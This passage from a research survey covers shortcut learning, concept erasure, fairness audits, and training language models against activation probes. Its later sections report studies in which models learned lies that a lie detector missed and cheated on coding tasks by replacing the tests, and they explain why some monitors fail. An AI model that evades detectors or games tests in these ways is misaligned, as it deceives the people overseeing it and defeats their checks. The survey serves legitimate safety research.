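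Li and colleagues describe the wider gaps as increased reliance on the other shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that a gap can widen without increased reliance. Suppose a classifier adds 3 points for the car, 2 for the background and 4 for the object, but subtracts the points for any cue that misleads. If only the object misleads, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the classifier is right. If training then removes the background's influence, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the classifier is wrong. The object still counts for 4 points, but the classifier has lost the 2 points from a background that happened to favour the right answer. When both cues mislead, removing the background's influence improves the total from −3 to −1.

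The UrbanCars results partly fit this account. When the classifier was trained with background labels, its accuracy was almost the same whether only the object was misleading (56.2 per cent) or both the object and the background were (56.8 per cent), as expected if it had stopped using the background. Accuracy with both cues misleading had doubled. The classifier may also have come to rely more on the object, since accuracy alone can't separate that effect from reduced use of the background.

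Alavi tested the account on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the influence of the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent in pictures where only the watermark misled the classifier. Accuracy in the classifier's worst group rose from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent, and reached 98.2 per cent after training dealt with both shortcuts. A developer would miss the losses by reporting only the worst group, and could miss the overall gain by reporting only one shortcut. Alavi used AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, so the results need independent checks, though the arithmetic of lost support is simple enough to verify by hand.

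*MiMu* (2025), a study of image and text models with several shortcuts, raises the possibility that a weak shortcut reduces a model's reliance on a strong one, but leaves the effects of such combinations open.

### Four outcomes behind a clean explanation

When a model has been trained with an explanation penalty, a map that highlights only the relevant region is consistent with four outcomes, each of which needs a separate test.

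| Outcome | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| No change in behaviour | A shifted test set for the penalised shortcut | Accuracy is no better than before the penalty |
| A regularisation effect | The same training with irrelevant or random marks | Accuracy improves as much as with correct marks |
| A switch to another shortcut | Changing each of the other shortcuts within the same image, before and after the penalty | The model's score now moves further, relative to its response to the relevant feature |
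| Real correction | All of these tests, plus changes to the relevant feature itself | Only correct marks give the full gain, other shortcuts gain no influence, and the answer follows the relevant feature |

A single model can show several of these outcomes at once. In Friedrich and colleagues' control on Decoy MNIST, for example, the gradient penalty gained a few points with misplaced marks and far more with correct ones. Regularisation could explain the small gain, but hardly the much larger one.

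The test for a switch has to measure the model's score as well as its final answer. Alavi trained classifiers on images with eight shortcuts that all pointed to the same answer. Changing one shortcut rarely altered the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A search based on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one based on changes in the score found all eight.

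Changing the relevant feature is necessary because the other tests cover only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, criticises the usual evaluations for confirming that a model avoids a known shortcut but not that it uses anything meaningful instead. In CLEVR-Hans3, a researcher could replace the large cube with a large sphere and leave everything else alone. A classifier that had learned the rule should then stop assigning the scene to its original class. A model might still pass this test by using the cube's shape together with some shortcut that nobody varied.

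None of these four studies trained a model to conceal anything. Training rewarded the models for a better explanation map or for relying less on one cue, and many different rules could earn that reward. In other work, researchers have deliberately trained classifiers to change their explanations while keeping their predictions the same. The tests in the table all measure behaviour, so a model could pass every one and still have information about the shortcut in its activations, which a probe might recover.

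## Audits of what remains after a bias has been trained away

The closest older precedent for training against a probe comes from research on fairness. Suppose a company screens job applications with a text classifier and doesn't want the classifier's decisions to depend on the applicant's gender. Deleting the gender entry isn't enough, because the wording of an application can reveal it. Researchers trained models to produce activations from which a second classifier could not predict gender, and some then audited the result by training a new probe to check whether gender could still be predicted. A probe can show that the information is present, but it takes a test of behaviour to show whether the model uses it, and the two results often differ.

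### Adversarial removal

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, audited a method that trains three networks together. An encoder turns a text into a list of activations. A task head predicts the task label from the activations, and an adversary predicts the protected attribute, such as gender, from the same activations. Each training step works as follows:

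1. The encoder converts a batch of texts into activations.
2. The task head and the adversary make their predictions, which gives a task loss and an adversary loss.
3. The task head's weights change to reduce the task loss, and the adversary's weights change to reduce the adversary loss.
4. The encoder's weights change to reduce the task loss minus λ times the adversary loss, so the activations become more useful to the task head and less useful to the adversary.

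A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary performs the last step. It passes the activations forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient returning from the adversary by −λ. This trains the encoder through a probe that is itself updated at every step, a more extreme version of the retraining that worries Nanda.

Elazar and Goldberg used Twitter messages. One task was to predict whether a message had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was to predict whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the writer's race (estimated from location and wording), gender and age. The data were balanced, so guessing gave 50 per cent accuracy. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new probe on the same messages, with the same architecture as the adversary.

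When the encoder was trained to predict sentiment while hiding race, the adversary predicted race with 49.0 per cent accuracy and a fresh probe with 56.0 per cent. On messages the encoder had never seen, a fresh probe reached 59.7 per cent. The table compares fresh probes on encoders trained with and without an adversary.

| Task | Attribute | Fresh probe, no adversary | Fresh probe, with adversary |
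|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the readable information about race in the sentiment task but only about a sixth of the information about gender, measured as accuracy above 50 per cent. The adversary's own accuracy stayed around 50 per cent in all four cases, so it did not reveal this difference.

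The gap surprised the researchers, who suspected that the encoder had removed the attributes only from its training messages. But new probes recovered the attributes from those messages too, with accuracies of 58 to 64 per cent.

A model with two parameters, s and w, suggests another possible cause. Let the attribute z be 1 or −1. The encoder outputs sz, and the adversary predicts z from the sign of wsz, so it is right when s and w have the same sign. Each training step changes w by ks and s by −kw, for some positive k. For very small steps this keeps s² + w² constant, so the two parameters circle around zero and never settle there. The adversary is right for about half of each circle, and its average accuracy is near 50 per cent. But s is almost never zero, so a fresh probe on the frozen encoder can recover the attribute perfectly. Real encoders have many activations, and Elazar and Goldberg's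 adversary fluctuated much less than this, so the example shows only that an adversary can score at chance while nothing has been removed.

Stronger adversaries helped a little. Using five adversaries at once lowered the fresh probe's accuracy on race in the sentiment task from 56.0 to 54.8 per cent, though using two raised it to 57.4, and with ten the encoder could not learn the task. Periodically restarting the adversary from random weights did not help further. When race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, a larger adversary left more information behind than the standard one did. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that developers should check it with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data. Their finding supports keeping some monitors out of training, though their results also show that training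 against the adversary removed some information.

### Deleting the direction that measures a bias

Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Researchers had measured a word's gender bias by its projection on a "gender direction", the embedding of "he" minus the embedding of "she". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) audited two methods that reduced this projection. One removed the gender direction from the finished embeddings of words that should be neutral. The other changed the training loss to concentrate gender information in one number in each embedding, which users could then drop.

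For each method, Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest bias in the original embeddings, half biased toward male and half toward female. They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the debiased words and tested it on the rest. It predicted the original bias with 88.9 per cent accuracy after the first method and 96.5 per cent after the second, compared with more than 98 per cent before debiasing. Even without labels, sorting the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters by similarity reproduced the division by gender with 92.5 per cent accuracy after the first method and 85.6 per cent after the second.

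Deleting the gender direction can leave most of the similarity between biased words intact. If g is that direction, scaled to length 1, deleting it from two embeddings u and v reduces their similarity u·v by (u·g)(v·g). Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.6 and each has a projection of 0.2 on g. The deletion only reduces their similarity to 0.56, so "nurse" remains close to the other words that used to have a female bias. The gender direction measured the bias well but contained only a small part of it.

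Some of the information the classifier recovered may be ordinary meaning. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, and an embedding that completely lost this similarity would be less useful. Gonen and Goldberg argue that a classifier for job applications could still learn to favour men from the cues that remain. That is plausible, but they didn't train one, so their audit shows that the information was present but not that any system used it.

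### Better behaviour with a more readable shortcut

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured both the presence and the use of bias in the same models. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This fails for "the nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the nurse". The shifted test set HANS consists of pairs with this kind of overlap, and Mendelson and Belinkov used the ones where the right answer is no.

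The debiasing methods first train a weak model that picks up the shortcut, then use its predictions to adjust the training of the main model, which was BERT in these experiments. One method multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, the loss is multiplied by 0.01 when p is 0.9 and by 0.81 when p is 0.1.

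Mendelson and Belinkov then removed each model's final classification layer and trained a new linear probe to detect the overlap from the activations. They scored the probe by compression, the number of bits needed to transmit the overlap labels without the probe divided by the number needed with it. Higher compression means the shortcut is easier to extract. The table gives results for BERT trained on MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs.

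| Model | Compression | Accuracy on HANS, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before training on the task | 1.9 | not tested |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Weighted loss, small weak model | 4.8 | 75.3 |

The shortcut misled the debiased model far less often, but a probe could extract it more easily from the model's activations. All eight debiased models in this experiment showed both changes, and raising γ from 1 to 4 made the shortcut still easier to extract. Across the datasets and shortcuts tested, extractability rose with robustness in six of seven comparisons. The exception was negation words in MNLI, where some models became no more robust but the shortcut still became easier to extract. Two models trained on another dataset also became more robust while the shortcut became harder to extract.

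These models were trained without a probe, so training did not reward them for evading one. The bias may have become more extractable because a model has to detect overlap to rely on it less. The weighted loss would encourage this, because it emphasises examples in which overlap is misleading. Mendelson and Belinkov caution that more extractable bias is not necessarily bad. A developer who used the fresh probe's results to choose among these models would have picked the ordinary one, which did worst on HANS.

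Debiasing doesn't always make biases more extractable. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeated the audit with several methods and found that its own method, DCT, made multiple biases less extractable, while all the others made them more extractable.

### Features that stand in for the concept

A newly trained probe may also succeed by using features other than the attribute's own. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that this can happen even when the attribute's own features predict it perfectly.

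Suppose two activations describe each person, m for profession and p for gender. In the training data, most men have (m, p) = (1, 1) and most women have (−1, −1), while a few men have (−1, 3) and a few women have (1, −3). The sign of p always gives the gender, so a probe doesn't need m. But common training losses lead to the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples. The margin is 1 if the probe uses only p and √2 if it uses m + p, so training produces a probe that also uses profession.

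If a developer deletes the direction that this probe found, the profession activation changes from m to (m − p)/2. A fair classifier that predicted profession from the sign of m would become unfair, because its predictions would now also depend on gender. For a woman with (1, −3) the new value is 2, but for a man with (1, 3) it is −1, so the classifier assigns him to the wrong profession.

Kumar and colleagues tested iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe to detect a concept, deletes the probe's direction from the model's representation, and repeats. They applied it to classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, which a good removal method should leave unchanged. On sentence pairs from MNLI, with negation words as the concept, accuracy fell to chance at every nonzero correlation tested between the task and the concept. On two Twitter datasets, it fell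 below 60 per cent. Stopping early didn't prevent the harm. In a test on artificial sentences, with sentence length as the concept, they stopped the removal at the first drop in accuracy. Changing the length then shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

Adversarial removal has a related weakness. Under some simplifying assumptions, Kumar and colleagues prove that an encoder can keep the concept, give the adversary the same accuracy as an encoder without it, and achieve a wider margin on the task. Training that rewards both goals then favours the encoder that keeps the concept. In their experiments, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words in MNLI but left a substantial amount, and it made no significant difference on the Twitter datasets. It also made a classifier that had not used the concept start to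 use it.

Audits are also harder to interpret when the task and the concept are correlated. If the two agree in 80 per cent of examples, a probe can predict the concept with 80 per cent accuracy from task information alone, so that score doesn't prove that the model still encodes the concept separately. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this problem by training and testing their fresh probes on balanced data.

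But Kumar and colleagues object to concluding that removal failed whenever a new probe finds the concept, since a model can contain a concept without using it. They propose instead to score how much the model uses the concept, based on examples where the usual link between task and concept fails. To compute the score, they divide the model's accuracy on those examples by a clean classifier's and take the absolute difference between the result and 1. If the clean classifier gets 80 per cent right and the model gets 60, the score is 0.25. On the artificial sentences, where the researchers could change the concept and measure the effect directly, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with that measurement. A developer worried about deception would find it hard to get the concept labels and clean classifier that the score requires.

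### Erasure with a guarantee

*LEACE* (2023), by researchers from EleutherAI and three other institutions, introduced a method of the same name that doesn't rely on a trained probe. It follows from a theorem that no linear predictor of an attribute can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the attribute. Equal averages are sufficient because they give a linear predictor the same average output for every value. If the loss is convex, as the usual training losses are, the predictor's average loss for each value is at least as large as the loss at that average output, so always giving that output does at least as well.

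LEACE makes the averages equal with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall average of the activations x. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P selects the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among all transformations of this type, it changes the activations least. When the researchers erased part-of-speech information from BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and a probe could still detect some of the information, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions and left nothing for a linear probe to learn.

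The guarantee covers only the average loss of linear predictors. Suppose an activation is 1 for 90 per cent of one group and −9 for the rest, and always 0 in a second group of equal size. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained with the usual loss learns nothing. Yet the rule "above one half means the first group" is right 95 per cent of the time, and a network with nonlinear units can easily apply it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of the other when the averages are equal. AUC measures this ranking, and in this example it is 0.9.

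The LEACE researchers also tested the method on a classifier that predicted people's professions from BERT's activations on short biographies. They measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly recognised members of a profession, averaged over professions. Erasing gender cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement.

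Refitting can restore a gap without breaking LEACE's guarantee. LEACE equalises the averages for men and women across the whole dataset, while the gap compares men and women within the same profession. Female and male surgeons may still differ in ways that cancel out once all professions are combined. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes these two requirements and describes a constraint that applies within each value of the task label.

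The experiment shows on a small scale what could happen if developers trained a model after an erasure. In most of the tests the model was frozen, so nothing pushed it to encode gender in another way. *LEACE* proposes including erasure in training but leaves open whether the model would then learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly. In the worst case, activations could contain the information in an encrypted form that no practical probe would find, so a newly trained probe's failure to find it doesn't prove that it is gone.

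Erasure can also help test whether a model uses a piece of information. The researchers erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text after the erasure and didn't change after the random deletions. This is good evidence that the model relies on part-of-speech information. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24 bits, probably because it damaged other useful features. Anyone who used only that method would have overestimated the model's reliance on part of speech.

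A model can encode a property most clearly in one layer and rely on it most in another. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information hurt performance most at layer 11, although previous work had found that probes decoded it best from earlier layers.

### Retraining only the last layer

A developer can also change what a model uses without removing anything. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studied classifiers trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. When 95 per cent of the training pictures showed the bird against its usual background, accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, was 73.8 per cent. When all of them did, it was 38.4 per cent. But on test pictures with plain grey backgrounds, both classifiers reached about 94 per cent, close to the 95.5 per cent of a classifier trained on grey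 backgrounds. Both had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

These classifiers started from a network trained on ImageNet, so they may already have learned features of birds. The researchers also trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with an easy digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the answer in training, the networks were wrong on every test picture in the worst group. Even so, a linear classifier fitted to their activations identified the bottom image with high accuracy in two of the three datasets. The exception combined digits with photographs of cars and trucks, and had the greatest difference in difficulty between the two halves. When the digit matched the answer in 99 per cent of the training pictures, the linear classifier worked on all three datasets.

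Last-layer retraining refits only a network's final layer, using a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. It matched or beat more complicated methods on standard tests. Because it leaves all the earlier activations unchanged, a probe for the image background on those activations would give the same reading before and after the correction, and anyone relying on that probe would conclude that nothing had changed.

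In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary training with methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. After they refitted the last layer on suitable data, the features from ordinary training were about as good as those from the specialised methods, while the choice of architecture and pre-training had a large effect. This suggests that some methods that seem to teach a model better features may mostly change how it weighs the ones it already has. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for caution: the two-layer image network it analyses quickly learns the shortcut and barely learns the intended feature, so a new last layer would have little of that feature to use.

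The method also needs examples in which the shortcut fails, so a developer usually has to identify the shortcut first.

### A penalty based on the angle between two probes

If a model can contain a shortcut without using it, a developer would want to know which shortcuts to penalize. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) proposes training two linear probes, one for the task and one for the shortcut, and taking the absolute cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. This value is 0 if the vectors are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line.

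Singh trained Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, language models with about a billion parameters each, on data in which a shortcut matched the answer 99 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, negative film reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the second, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1" and negative ones with "Speaker 2". In the third, the shortcut was word overlap in pairs of sentences. The penalty discouraged correlation between the activations' projections on the two probe directions, which Singh refitted every ten steps. The table gives accuracy on test data without the shortcut, and the gap between that and accuracy on data with the shortcut.

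| Shortcut | Model | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Gap, no penalty | Gap, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 | 30.2 | 20.3 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 | 37.4 | 27.3 |
| Speaker | Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Speaker | Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Overlap | Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| Overlap | Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 | 13.0 | 2.6 |

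The penalty helped with capitals and overlap but not with the speaker labels, although probes could detect those almost perfectly. For the speaker labels, the shortcut and task directions were already nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.01, so the penalty had little to change. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the task's, and that being detectable by a probe is not enough to make it harmful.

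The cosine may predict whether this penalty will help, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the shortcut. Without the penalty, the gap for speaker labels was almost as large as the gap for overlap, so both models were relying on the labels despite the small cosine. JTT, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong, reduced the speaker gap to 11.9 points for Llama and 9.1 for Gemma. The two probes can be perpendicular even when the model relies on the shortcut. Suppose adding a speaker label raises two activations by 1 each. If the task probe reads the first activation and the shortcut probe reads the second, their directions are perpendicular, but the label still changes the task score.

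The size of the benefit also needs confirmation. All four accuracy gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which would be a remarkable coincidence in six separate experiments. Singh reports the penalty's results for only one random seed.

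## Language models trained with detectors that read activations

A language model that writes its own replies can lower a lie detector's score by telling the truth, wording the lie differently, or writing the same lie with different activations. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when training leads to the truth and when it leads to reworded lies. Their design excluded the possibility of the same lie with different activations.

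In preference training, people compare two replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. People who don't know the facts may prefer a comforting lie. Cundy and Gleave imagine a developer with many cheap labellers, who prefer deceptive replies when they don't notice the deception, and a few expensive ones, who always notice and object. The developer uses a lie detector to choose which replies the expensive labellers check.

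To test this arrangement, the researchers used GPT-4o and two other commercial models to write about 65,000 conversations. Each contains background facts for an AI assistant, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply. In one, a fault has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply reports the fault and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it, so the researchers knew which replies were lies.

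The researchers' lie detector was a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of each reply. They fitted it by logistic regression on 5 per cent of the conversations. It scored a random lie above a random truthful reply 99.3 per cent of the time, and in one example it still detected a lie after the researchers had translated it into Russian or turned it into verse. But it depended partly on wording. The researchers chose how many lies it caught by moving its threshold. It wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of truthful replies when set to catch about 68 per cent of lies, and 1 per cent when set to catch 91 per cent.

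They then labelled 58,500 other conversations. An undetected lie got a reward of 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. They turned these rewards into preferences with the formula

P(lie preferred) = e^L / (e^L + e^T),

where L is the reward for the lie and T is the reward for the truth. An undetected lie therefore has a 73 per cent chance of beating the truth, and a detected lie has a 12 per cent chance. The paper's text gives 5 per cent for the detected lie, which would be right if the two rewards differed by 3 points instead of 2. Either way, the labels strongly favour the truth over a detected lie.

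Finally, the researchers trained Llama on the labelled pairs with one of two algorithms. DPO makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several new replies to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The scores come from a reward model, a separate network trained on the labelled pairs to predict which replies the labellers prefer. The detector affects Llama's weights only through the labels, although GRPO uses a reward learned from those labels.

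### The average lie and the undetected lie

If the detector catches a share d of all lies, an average lie earns

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

The truth gets a reward of 1, so lying gets a lower average reward than telling the truth once d, the share of lies the detector catches, exceeds one third. The detectors in these experiments caught at least half of the lies, so every detector should have made honesty the better choice for a model that couldn't tell which lies would escape.

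The same arithmetic shows why a developer might want a detector. In an example from the paper's appendix, 10 per cent of 120,000 replies are lies, and a detector catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the truthful replies. Training the detector and checking everything it flags takes about 18,000 expert checks. If the experts checked 18,000 replies at random instead, they would find only 15 per cent of the lies. By the formula above, an average lie would earn −0.4 with the detector but 1.55 with random checks, which is more than a truthful reply would earn.

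The table shows the results of three of the training runs. GPT-4o classified each reply as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human labels 91 per cent of the time.

| Training | Lies caught in the labelled data, per cent | Reward for an average lie | Lies after training, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22 |
| GRPO | 95 | −0.85 | 8 |
| GRPO | 57 | 0.29 | 93 |
| DPO | 82 | −0.46 | 15 |

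The model in the third row lied almost every time. If a share q of a model's lies escapes detection, lying earns 3q − 1 on average, which is more than the truth earns when q is above two thirds. In the labelled data for this run, q was 43 per cent, so an average lie earned much less than the truth. But the model could earn more by lying if it favoured the kinds of lie that the detector tended to miss, so that more than two thirds of its lies escaped detection.

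In this experiment, g in the inequality g > c + λp is 1, because an undetected lie earns one point more than the truth. Detection subtracts 3 points, so λ is 3. If disguising a lie doesn't lower the reward, lying earns more on average than telling the truth whenever the detector catches fewer than a third of the disguised lies, however many ordinary lies it catches.

Models trained with GRPO were mostly honest above a certain detection rate, but below it deception rates rose abruptly to more than 85 per cent. The paper gives different values for this threshold, between about 60 and 75 per cent. One reason for the rise may be that weaker detectors left the reward model more examples of lies that escape detection. The labelled data contained about 2,900 undetected lies when the detector caught 95 per cent of lies, and about 25,000 when it caught 57 per cent.

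Cundy and Gleave tested this idea with a better-informed reward model, trained on the exact reward for each reply instead of noisy preferences. GRPO then kept producing deceptive models at detection rates up to about 75 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent before. The more accurate reward model led to more lying because it reproduced the detector's mistakes more faithfully. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole rise in deception. When the detection rate fell from 88 to 70 per cent, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised rose only from about 35 to 55 per cent, but the deception rate rose from about 25 to 90 per cent. A small change in the reward model could have a large effect if it gives lying a slightly higher reward than honesty, since reinforcement learning then keeps pushing the model towards lying.

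### Exploration and the KL penalty

DPO models lied in fewer than 25 per cent of their replies at realistic detection rates, and the rate rose gradually as detection got worse. The original model lied 22 per cent of the time, often when the background facts stated that somebody was forcing the assistant to lie, so a rate near 25 per cent is no improvement. But DPO did not lead to the near-constant lying that GRPO produced from the same labelled pairs.

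The main difference between GRPO and DPO is that GRPO let the model explore, by having it write eight replies to each question and scoring each one, so it could try new lies. DPO uses only the two replies already in the data. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the DPO model learns roughly how often labellers prefer a lie but not which lies escape the detector. The figures are consistent with this. At a detection rate of 82 per cent, the formula implies that labellers prefer the lie in about 23 per cent of pairs, and the DPO model lied in 15 per cent of its replies.

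The KL penalty kept the GRPO model close to a reference model that had learned to imitate the preferred replies and rarely lied. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, the result depended largely on the strength of this penalty, and the model lied less as the penalty increased. With a weak penalty, about 90 per cent of replies were undetected lies, and at the weakest settings the replies degenerated into variations on one template. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90 per cent of lies.

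A strong KL penalty keeps undetected lies rare for the same reason it limited disguised cheating in the earlier coding example. But Cundy and Gleave warn that developers of reasoning models now use ever weaker KL penalties, so this protection may be missing where it is most needed.

Cundy and Gleave calculate that using the detector's verdict as the label, without an expert to check it, would avoid 48,600 expert checks in a typical set-up. In preliminary runs, this version also produced mostly honest models when the detector caught 80 to 90 per cent of lies. But deception rose again above 90 per cent, where the lower threshold also flags many truthful replies. Without an expert to overrule the detector, those replies receive a reward of −1, the same as a detected lie. So lowering the threshold until the detector catches almost every lie isn't enough to make this version safe.

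### What the frozen detector rules out

Cundy and Gleave scored every reply by giving its text to the original model and reading that model's activations, so the trained model could affect the score only through the words it wrote. The deceptive models had therefore learned to write lies that the detector would have missed even before training. Any change in how they represented lies internally couldn't have lowered their scores.

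Freezing the detector prevented one kind of evasion but not the other. The remaining kind is easier to check, because anyone with the background facts can see that the reply is false, as GPT-4o did. Most lies from the GRPO model in the third row of the table scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful replies. A developer could have caught these by lowering the threshold, though this would also have produced more false alarms.

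The experiment therefore doesn't test Nanda's worry that training could leave a model with representations that no probe can read. Testing that would require a probe on the trained model's own activations, like the fresh probes in the fairness audits.

### Rewarding corrections to made-up claims

The Goodfire research that McGrath mentions also used a frozen copy, but the result was more favourable. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted Gemma 3 12B, a language model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Their procedure has four steps:

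1. The model answers a question, and a probe picks out the claims that somebody could check.
2. A second probe estimates the chance that each claim is made up.
3. If the estimate is high, the model decides in a separate exchange whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
4. Another probe estimates whether the retraction or correction solved the problem. The reward is this estimate multiplied by two scores from the original model, one for readability and one for staying on the subject.

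The probes in the last step read the activations of the original model while it processes the trained model's text. Prasad and colleagues trained all the probes to imitate the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. They estimate that computing the reward with probes cost about $3,800 for 300 training steps, compared with $344,000 if Gemini had judged every attempt.

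The trained system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model, but only part of this reduction came from training. The original model made roughly 30 per cent fewer false claims when given the same probes and inserted corrections without extra training. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model writing without help, 13 from claims it successfully corrected or retracted, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made it more careful about later claims. To reach 58 per cent, the system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, though removing this step made only a small difference.

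Several checks suggest that the improvement was real. Gemini judged the final claims, so fooling a probe wouldn't have been enough, although Gemini and the probes it trained may share some errors. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with the original's 63.6, so it had not improved just by making fewer claims. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers for qualities such as completeness and clarity, it preferred the trained model's answer in 50.9 per cent of them.

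The probes also kept working after training. In one run, Prasad and colleagues chose the best correction by reading the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, and the share of successful corrections hardly changed. The scores of the probes that find and assess suspicious claims were never part of the reward. In the trained model's ordinary answers, these probes flagged 61 per cent of the false claims, and 88 per cent of the claims they flagged were false.

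Prasad and colleagues conclude that the behaviour was easier to learn than evading the probe, though they add that more training might reverse this. The task makes the behaviour easier to learn because a model that doubts its claim can always withdraw it. Retracting was so much easier than correcting that the researchers added a constraint targeting 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. A false correction received no extra reward for being false, whereas Cundy and Gleave gave extra reward for every successful lie.

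### Cheating on coding problems

*Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 post on a project that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, tested a probe on a model trained to solve programming problems. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard problems and deliberately left a loophole that let it replace the tests with its own. Before training, it cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09 per cent of its answers. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning with no monitor, it cheated in 79 per cent.

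They trained a probe on activations from the original model, using examples of cheating and honest answers to the same kind of problem. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution whenever the probe flagged an answer. They did not pass a gradient through the probe. None of the three models they trained this way learned to cheat, although the probe classified only about 80 per cent of answers correctly during training.

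The researchers also tried discarding the flagged answers instead of penalising them. When the probe did the flagging, one of three models learned to cheat. Discarding an answer removes the reward for that cheat but doesn't make cheating less attractive than honest work. Even with a perfect monitor, attempts to cheat slowly increased when the researchers only discarded the successful ones.

For comparison, the researchers simulated a monitor with 90 per cent accuracy by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. One of the three models trained with this penalty learned to cheat, whereas none of the three trained with the less accurate probe did. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect something that precedes cheating. But the difference could easily be chance, and they warn that results varied widely between runs.

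*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* extends this work to ten runs per condition and 400 training steps. Most of its models trained with a simple probe penalty learned to cheat. The probe's training data probably explain much of the difference from the earlier result, because the new probe had learned from other kinds of task, while the earlier one had seen this particular cheat. A probe trained on answers from the same coding task did suppress cheating, although it was less reliable in runs that had not supplied its examples. The method therefore worked when the probe's designers could show it the fault in advance, much as annotators did for explanation penalties.

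The pattern of a monitor's errors also mattered more than their number. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy. The simulated monitors' errors were random, so they didn't regularly miss any one kind of cheat. In the terms used for the lie detector, a model can't raise q if every lie has the same chance of going undetected.

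### How often the model has to succeed honestly

The rewards in the coding task make it possible to calculate when honest work pays. An answer earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests. Suppose a monitor is right with probability a, makes its errors at random and subtracts 3 for each flag. A cheat always passes the tests, so it earns 3.5 − 3a on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns

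0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a),

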